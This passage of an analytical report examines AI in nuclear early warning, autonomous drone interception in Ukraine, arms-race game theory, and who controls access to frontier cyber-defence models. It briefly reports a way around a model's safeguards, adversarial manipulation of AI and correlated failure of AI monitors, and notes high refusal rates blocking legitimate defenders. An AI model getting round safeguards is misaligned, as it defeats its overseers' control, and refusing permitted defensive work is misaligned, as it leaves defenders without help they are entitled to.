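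Better AI might also have prevented Petrov's false alarm. A program that tracked the sun's position could have warned that clouds were likely to reflect sunlight into the satellite's sensors, and even a simple check could have caught the numbers that made no sense in 1980. AI could also shorten the analysis. If it finished in one minute instead of four, the president would have three more minutes to think. These are good reasons to use AI in warning, and the main question is what the people who receive its conclusions can still check.

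Suppose an AI system wrongly advises a launch in one of every hundred alarms. A reviewer with independent evidence rejects 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations, so one alarm in a thousand leads to a mistaken launch. A reviewer who sees only the system's own summary rejects 10 per cent of them, so nine alarms in a thousand do. These figures are invented and far too high for any real nuclear force, but a policy that required only human approval would allow either reviewer, despite the ninefold difference in mistaken launches.

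The list of options matters as much as the estimate. If an AI system offers three kinds of strike, a tired president may choose among them and never consider waiting. Human staff can also narrow the choice, as Blair's account of the hurried conference call suggests, but they may disagree with one another in front of the president. If one model assesses the warning, writes the options and checks the work, an early mistake can pass through all three steps. AI monitors from a single company are vulnerable to the same common-cause failure.

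Rendall and colleagues add that adversaries can manipulate AI systems and that leaders may rely on them too heavily in a crisis. To reduce these risks, a government could show leaders the satellite and radar reports separately, have a second team prepare options without seeing the first list, and always include the option of waiting. It could also test human oversight by including convincing false alarms in exercises and counting how many the people in charge reject. If they approve almost all of them, their approval isn't providing much control.

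The army's experience with Patriot suggests that such training helps, but crews still made similar mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Patriot crews at least practise as part of their job. Presidents have rarely taken part in nuclear exercises, so the person who makes the final decision may have the least practice in saying no.

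## Drone defence in Ukraine and the race towards autonomy

Defenders in Ukraine face several hundred cheap drones a day, whereas Patriot and Phalanx crews prepare for a few expensive missiles at a time. Each side has spent the war countering the other's latest weapon, and several of these countermeasures have moved work from pilots to software. Ukraine is therefore a good case for studying whether a defender under heavy attack has to hand decisions to AI, and whether rivals push each other into doing so.

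### From remote control to automated interceptors

| Step | Why it came | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drones | They find and hit targets cheaply from a distance | Everything; a pilot picks the target and steers by live video |
| Jamming | It cuts the pilot's radio link | Where and when to jam |
| Guidance without a radio link | The drone can finish its attack despite jamming | Usually the target, which the pilot marks before the software takes over |
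| Mass raids | They overwhelm the defences | Targets and routes, mostly before launch |
| Interceptor drones | Missiles are too scarce and expensive to use on every drone | A pilot chases the target and hits it |
| Automated interceptors | Pilots are too few for large raids | Whether to launch, and possibly whether to attack |

Small battlefield drones, most of them flown by a pilot, are still by far the most numerous. Ukrainian forces neutralized more than 43,000 of them in October, in addition to intercepting more than 8,000 air targets (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026).

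Jamming needs no AI, and Ukraine is still expanding it. Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, describes a large jamming system that now protects the capital from remotely controlled Shaheds. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. Early versions flew to coordinates entered before launch, so they had no control link to jam. Remotely controlled versions have a radio link that lets an operator steer them in flight, and defenders can try to jam that link.

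Drone makers usually get around jamming by letting software steer the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and an image-recognition program keeps the drone pointed at it even if the signal fails. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi describes growing use of AI-guided drones, explains why jamming may lose its effect, and discusses whether dummy targets can fool the software. There seems to be no public count of these drones. Drones that choose their own targets are rarer. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) think armed forces have used them in a few cases but have not adopted them widely. The activists want a ban, so they have little reason to understate how often these drones are used.

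Russia also responded by launching drones in large numbers. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that it launched 2,500 in one week of May 2026. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which are small, fast and cheap enough to lose. Their combat flights rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March, though the defence ministry credited several air defence systems for the increase.

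Russia then switched to jet engines, launching about 350 jet-powered Shaheds in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which shoot at drones from the ground, used to have about a minute to react. Against faster drones they may have only six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

Ukraine has since become much better at stopping jet-powered drones. It intercepted about 55 per cent of them in September, according to a figure from President Zelensky cited in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026), and about two-thirds in October, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026). The figures for the last week in the table come from h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень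 22–28 листопада* (2026). The number of October launches is an estimate, calculated by dividing the ministry's 2,688 interceptions by two-thirds.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,230 | 41 |
| October | about 4,030 | 67% | about 1,340 | 43 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 255 | 36 |

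The last column hardly changes. Ukraine raised its success rate by 22 percentage points, but Russia offset most of the gain by launching more drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's warship has a similar problem, since it fares worse as both sides fire more missiles. All these figures come from Ukraine, and results for single raids can mislead. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) relates that the air force reported stopping 84 per cent of the jet drones in a daytime attack on 30 September. The average for that month was 55 per cent.

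Ordinary Shaheds are now much less of a threat. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said on 6 December that his forces stop 95 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the weather. The General Staff gave a lower figure for the last week of November, 91 per cent for all the slower drones, including decoys (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

Drapatyi credits piloted F-16 fighters with 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones shot down. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026) reports that at the end of August Ukraine was still testing four interceptor drones that might be fast enough to catch them. The STING S, a new interceptor, was moving towards mass production in September after its first successes. In November a brigade said that its ground robot had shot down a jet-powered drone.

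Automated interceptors exist, but they are known mostly from announcements. In June, a system that automates 95 per cent of an interception passed combat tests against Shaheds, according to Zavadska's *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (2026). УНН's *Перехватчики нового поколения* (2026) attributes the figure to the defence ministry and places the tests in the Kharkiv region. The 95 per cent covers everything from launch to the destruction of the target, according to 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026), but it is unclear whether the other 5 per cent is a routine check or the decision to attack. In July, РБК-Україна's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026) presented LITAVR as the world's first fully autonomous copter-type interceptor, able to take off and chase a drone by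 itself. The reported tests and video do not show how many such systems are in service.

On this evidence, Ukraine's air defence did not yet rely on AI so heavily at the end of 2026 that it would have failed without it. Without AI, Ukraine would probably have made fewer interceptions, but its jammers, guns, missiles and pilots would have kept working. Intercepting the jets required a faster aircraft rather than better software. The software in an interceptor also has to run on a cheap drone and recognize another drone against the sky, which takes far less than a frontier model.

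### What it costs to stop a raid

Drapatyi also said that Ukraine was short of air-to-air missiles. If F-16s shot down 40 per cent of the 871 jets destroyed in the last week of November, they destroyed about 350, or 50 a day. At one missile each, that would take 50 missiles a day for one type of target. The true number may be lower, because fighters can also use their guns.

If a defender keeps firing at each drone until a shot hits it, the average cost of stopping a drone is the price of a shot divided by the chance that it hits. Real prices vary with the model and the contract, so the prices and hit rates below are assumed round numbers. The example raid has 500 drones at $50,000 each, which costs the attacker $25 million.

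| Weapon | Price of a shot | Chance of a hit | Cost per drone stopped | Cost of stopping 500 | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-to-air missile | $500,000 | 80% | $625,000 | $312.5 million | $12.50 |
| Interceptor drone against propeller drones | $5,000 | 40% | $12,500 | $6.25 million | $0.25 |
| Interceptor drone against jets | $5,000 | 10% | $50,000 | $25 million | $1.00 |

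The last column is the offence-defence balance. With missiles the defender loses the exchange badly, and with interceptors it wins against slow drones and breaks even against jets. An interceptor remains cheaper than a missile in this example even if it hits less than once in a hundred attempts, so the price of interceptors isn't what limits their use. (If jets cost more to build than propeller drones, the last row is too kind to the attacker.)

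The cost of a defence also has to be weighed against the damage it prevents. Spending $625,000 to stop a drone is worthwhile if the drone would otherwise have destroyed a $5 million power transformer. Russia also sends decoys with no warhead in the same raids, so a defender saves money by telling them apart from armed drones. Ukraine also needs its expensive air defence missiles to stop ballistic missiles, which small interceptor drones can't catch. From September to November it stopped only 26 ballistic missiles, about 8 per cent of those Russia fired, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Each air defence missile that Ukraine fires at a Shahed leaves one fewer for targets that nothing else can stop.

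### How many pilots a raid needs

An interceptor drone is cheap, but somebody has to fly it. Suppose each engagement takes a pilot 15 minutes, from launch to hit. Stopping 500 drones then takes 125 hours of piloting. If the drones arrive evenly over five hours, 25 pilots can stop them all, each handling 20. If they all arrive within half an hour, each pilot has time for only two, so the defender needs 250 pilots.

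This count assumes that:

- every interceptor hits at the first attempt;
- a pilot flies one interceptor at a time and needs no break;
- every pilot is within reach of the next target;
- the defender tries to stop every drone, with interceptors alone.

The first assumption is the most generous. At the 40 per cent hit rate from the cost example, each attacking drone takes two and a half attempts on average, and the half-hour raid needs 625 pilots. At 10 per cent, the rate for jets, it needs 2,500, although the interceptors cost no more than the attacking drones. Ukraine would run out of pilots long before it ran out of money. The third assumption also matters, because a team near Odesa can't help Kharkiv. Flying interceptors remotely from anywhere in the country would solve part of that problem, but would give Russia a longer radio link to jam.

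Raids of 500 drones are plausible. The worst week of May averaged about 357 drones a day and the last week of November about 273. The attacker also chooses the timing, and concentrating the same 500 drones into half an hour multiplies the number of pilots the defender needs by ten. The defender must then keep hundreds of pilots on duty who are idle most nights, rely more on jammers and guns, or automate.

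If the system announced in June saved 95 per cent of a pilot's *time*, each engagement would need 45 seconds of human attention, and 13 people could handle the half-hour raid. (Automating 95 per cent of the process may not save 95 per cent of the time.) Each person would make about 40 decisions in a row, with less time for each than the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado. Human approval at that pace could become a formality. So premise 1, that attacks outrun people, holds here because of how many drones come at once, and would hold even if every drone were slow and unsophisticated.

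Mistakes by an interceptor drone would usually do less harm than mistakes by the Patriot missile system, since the drone carries a small warhead and Ukraine has little civilian air traffic in wartime. But F-16s hunt jet-powered drones in the same sky, so an interceptor that picks its own targets must be able to tell a fast drone from a friendly fighter.

### When delegating pays

Whether a state lets software decide on attacks may also depend on what its rival does. In a simple game that illustrates this, two states each choose between keeping a person in charge of every attack and letting machines decide. The numbers are invented units of benefit, with state A's listed first.

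| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps control, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping control. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and nothing by keeping control. A gets more by delegating in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept control. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race.

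Delegation can also cause accidents, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft or starting a fight that neither government wanted. Subtracting an accident cost of 1.5 from whoever delegates changes the game:

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A delegates | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If B keeps control, A now prefers to keep control too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. If B delegates, A still prefers to delegate, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. Each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome is stable if both keep control or if both delegate. Which of these happens depends on what they expect of each other. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt.

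Let *t* be A's estimate of the chance that B will keep control, and *a* the accident cost. A's expected payoff is 3 × *t* from keeping control and 2 × *t* + 2 − *a* from delegating, so keeping control is better when *t* > 2 − *a*. With an accident cost of 1.5, this means A must think B is more likely than not to keep control. With a cost of 1.2, A must be more than 80 per cent sure. If the cost is below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If it is above 2, both states keep control even if each expects the other to delegate.

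Governments act on what they believe the accident cost to be. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army was overconfident in Patriot because none of the system's near misses had ended in a loss. A state that estimates the accident cost at 0.8 when it is really 1.5 will think it is in a dilemma and delegate, even though it could have settled safely with its rival.

Trust is harder to build for software than for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. AI has no comparable test. A drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, which an army can change after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, in which states share information without agreeing on limits.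 In the game, a state that tells a rival about accidents could raise the rival's estimate of *a*, and being open about how its own weapons work could raise *t*.

### Which game the war resembles

Whether a state should delegate control to AI seems to depend on the weapon. An accidental nuclear launch would do so much harm that a state whose forces can survive a first strike should keep humans in control whatever its rival does, and several nuclear states have promised to do so. Accidents with interceptor drones would do little harm and the benefit of delegation is large, so delegating is worthwhile whatever the rival does.

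Attack drones that choose human targets fall somewhere in between. They can kill civilians or surrendering soldiers, but this affects the game only if the government that delegates targeting to them wants to avoid those deaths. Such drones remain rare, which is equally consistent with an assurance game in which both sides are holding back and with software that isn't yet good enough to be worth using. Observers could distinguish between these explanations only if the software became reliable and armies still didn't use it.

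The war also differs from the game, where keeping control becomes a disadvantage because the other side delegates. In Ukraine, it becomes a disadvantage because Russia jams radio links and launches hundreds of drones at once, neither of which requires autonomy. Ukraine would have less reason to automate its interceptors if Russia launched fewer drones, but a Russian promise to keep a person in charge of every attack would hardly change those reasons.

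### The arms-race label

Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. In a 2021 essay, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre objected to calling the competition in AI an arms race. Scholars use the term for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and military spending on AI was then too small a part of defence budgets to qualify. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that most of its uses are civilian. Scharre still thought the competition could be dangerous, because states that fear falling behind may skimp on testing and faster weapons may speed up war beyond human control.

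Calling the contest a race can add to the danger. In the assurance game, officials who hear every day that a race is on will lower their estimate of *t*. Once it falls below the threshold, they will delegate, even though they would have preferred that nobody did. Rendall and colleagues see a similar risk in the contest to build highly advanced AI. They note that the story of a race between the United States and China has already taken hold in Washington. In their judgement, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears. They also cite a 2023 article by the AI researcher Katja Grace, who compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may reach it sooner, but may also break the ice under everybody. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class race dynamics as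 a "risk amplifier" because they create pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing.

Parts of Scharre's case look weaker in 2026. Drones in Ukraine fit the scholars' definition well, except that the two sides are already at war. Russia went from about 350 jets in June to roughly 4,000 in October, and Ukraine responded by hurrying to develop new interceptors. According to an article that Fenbert cites, Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons next year. But these are races in numbers, engines and production. The evidence for a race to remove people from the decision is much weaker, and treating the two as the same makes delegation seem more inevitable than it is.

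### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is trying to speed up its own adoption of drones. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. Hegseth promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). The army, navy and other services will each set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

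An internal memo of 30 November sets the timetable. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists its main dates:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the powers the command needs |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
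| 1 October 2027 | Begin operating |

Creating a combatant command requires legislation. Under the memo, if Congress does not act in time, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". One year from announcement to first operations is very fast for a new military headquarters, and a fifth of the time GCHQ has given Cyber Shield.

The command is still a plan, and it may involve less autonomy than its name implies. It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer, and many of those drones have pilots. The memo also gives it the aim of "winning the cost exchange", the problem shown in the table of missiles and interceptors. An army can win that exchange with cheap drones that people fly, but given the pilot count, one that buys drones by the hundred thousand will probably soon look for ways to use them with fewer people.

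### The UN decision of November 2026

Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook at once, without success.

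The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block rules on autonomous weapons, including the states with the most to gain from those weapons. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere, without the consensus rule. That would probably produce a stronger text, but fewer of the countries that matter most would take part.

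A binding rule could help in the assurance game by making each side more confident that the other will hold back, but only if violations are likely to be discovered. It would do little in a prisoner's dilemma unless it also punished the state that delegates. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. A commitment to draft rules is some evidence that governments see a shared interest in restraint, though a government that wants more time to develop its weapons could sign it too.

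Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said at the talks that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." In Ukraine, Russia went from a few hundred jets a month to a few thousand in only about four months, and Ukraine raised its interception rate from 55 to 77 per cent in about two. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work in October 2027, before the two years of drafting are over. Rules about a particular kind of drone could be out of date before anyone signs them. A rule about what a machine may attack without a person's approval would last longer, and it could allow interceptors that hit only other machines while restricting drones that hunt people. US policy already makes a similar distinction by exempting some defensive weapons from extra review.

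## Who controls access to the strongest defensive models

An army can own the software in its interceptor drones and keep using it even if the maker objects, but a hospital that wants the strongest AI to look for flaws in its systems has to rent it from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The company can refuse the hospital or end the service, and the US government can order it to do either. People and institutions would hold this power even if AI systems never acted without approval.

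### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose defenders

At first, Anthropic itself chose which defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with eleven outside launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and CrowdStrike. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. In June it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It chose mainly by how much harm an attack could do. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on any single hospital could. By then, organizations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

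In October Anthropic let other defenders apply for its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the higher ones allow more dangerous work:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
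| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with permission, building attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attacking critical systems with permission, such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show photo identification, and organizations must show their business registration. Most members have to let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Every applicant for the top tier, including a European company that tests power grids, needs approval from Anthropic, an American company, after a review that the US government helps conduct.

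OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Adults and organizations can apply for its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but only businesses can apply for Daybreak Red. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every run, has its standard safeguards for Blue members and refuses fewer requests only for Red members. Access to a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI considers, among other things, how far an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that probably favours large security companies. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission.

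Under these rules, a volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply to use Mythos 5.2 with fewer restrictions for defensive work, but normally can't do the same with GPT-6.2 Astra. A twenty-person firm with nobody responsible for security fits neither programme well. Neither company offers its models in China, so a hospital there has to use other models.

Some of these defenders can benefit indirectly. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that customers on its enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their code, and that security companies would build the model into their products. The customer receives a patch or an alert but can't instruct the model, which makes misuse much harder. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits to organizations that help secure open-source software.

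### Whom restriction helps

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the aim as equipping trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 that passed risky requests to an older model. Anthropic admitted that some legitimate security work would also be sent to the older model.

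The example of a program with 100 flaws shows which defenders have most reason to complain. Suppose again that a strong model raises a user's chance of finding each flaw from 50 to 90 per cent. The table shows how many flaws attackers can still use, depending on who has the model and how many flaws the defender repairs after finding them.

| Who has the strong model | Defender repairs everything it finds | Defender repairs 12% of what it finds |
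|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 47 |
| The defender only | 5 | 45 |
| Both sides | 9 | 80 |
| Attackers only | 45 | 85 |

Access to the model greatly helps a defender that repairs everything, especially once attackers have it too, but barely helps one that repairs little. A defender that repairs little still loses a lot when attackers get the model. Restricting access can therefore protect slow defenders even though they don't get the model either, but only until attackers get an open-weight model that is as good.

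The strongest argument against restriction is that competent defenders are shut out or have their requests refused by the models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across frontier models. Hugging Face had this problem in July, during an attack. The early programmes were also tiny compared with the need. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 organizations that had access in June made up 0.1% of it.

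Selective access also affects competition. A security company with a strong model can build products that a rival without one can't match, and the AI company deciding which of them gets access may sell security products itself. Anthropic and OpenAI currently decide whom to admit to their programmes, though Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such projects.

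### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

Hours after Anthropic announced the June expansion, the Trump administration signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop calls scaled back. The order proposed a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly imposes no licensing requirement. Early access could help defenders, because officials might discover a dangerous ability in time to warn hospitals, but it would also give officials up to a month to press a company to delay the release.

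Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a mandatory export-control directive that arrived ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* explains that the company had no way to apply a nationality rule at the time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

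The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. If this account is complete, the government withdrew a defensive tool because it had been used for ordinary defensive work. But Anthropic has an interest in playing down a fault in its product, and officials may have had evidence they did not share.

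The directive showed that the US government could deny a defence to almost any customer of an American AI company, at home or abroad, within hours. Anthropic's older models did stay available, so an organization that had used Mythos Preview could presumably go back to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. With such checks, a future order could cut off foreign defenders while American defenders kept their access. Such an order would do less damage overall, but the government might find it easier to give.

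Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that no law sets a fair and transparent process for doing so. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the voluntary arrangement has become a licensing system in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". If these decisions are secret, defenders may not know which models they were denied.

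### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon feared that its supplier, Anthropic, would cut it off. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include a right to "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to accept this term on 26 February, and the next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days.

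The Pentagon worried that Anthropic's software might stop working when soldiers needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes an official's memorandum from the court's opinion. The memorandum cited Anthropic's power to change the model and its safeguards, and an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch", and it considers AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On that account, the dispute was more about who would have the final say over Claude's use than about any planned use.

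Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts split over them. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin blocked both the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim".

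On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority reasoned that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, and that even without a kill switch the company shaped each new version through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

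The Washington ruling still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, which is a short record for a forecast.

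Anthropic could refuse the military certain uses, or train a later model to refuse them. The Pentagon could end Anthropic's military business, but only by giving up a product it had built into its systems. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of something so important should not keep control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk, which can discourage other suppliers from setting their own limits.

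### The request to pause cryptography research

Banks, hospitals and messaging services use cryptography to keep data secret and to prove who sent it. In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research into breaking cryptography. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency also wanted the companies to confine further work to a small team in close contact with it. VandeHei adds that Google had also reported unexpectedly fast progress to the government, though to a lesser extent, and that some officials feared China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. Barrett (2026) describes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* how the NSA pushed back against the reports on 8 December.

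On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but did not name the affected cryptography or publish their own methods. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but did not announce a pause.

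Defenders can act despite this secrecy because the remedy is already public, whereas they could not write a patch for an ordinary software flaw kept this secret. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027. A bank can do the same without knowing which older method is weak. Knowing the details would still help, because few organizations can replace everything at once and a bank could start with the systems most at risk.

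The official warnings did not help defenders set priorities. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other agencies it said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) concludes that knowledge of where cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Together, these companies and officials could deny every other defender an early warning. The NSA is in an especially awkward position because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it may have its own uses for a weakness that others don't know about.

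Secrecy protects people whose systems still use the old methods, as long as nobody else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third could too. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is choosing its new methods now, and it is better to learn that one is weak before everybody has adopted it. Green's argument is weaker for the old methods, because a delay of a few months could give hospitals and banks time to switch.

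### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A supplier can also take away a defence by accident. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything and is hard for intruders to switch off. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of detection settings. Because the file was not a new version of the program, it also reached customers who had chosen to delay new versions until others had tried them.

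The new settings called for 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of a list in memory and crashed. A crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, and Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

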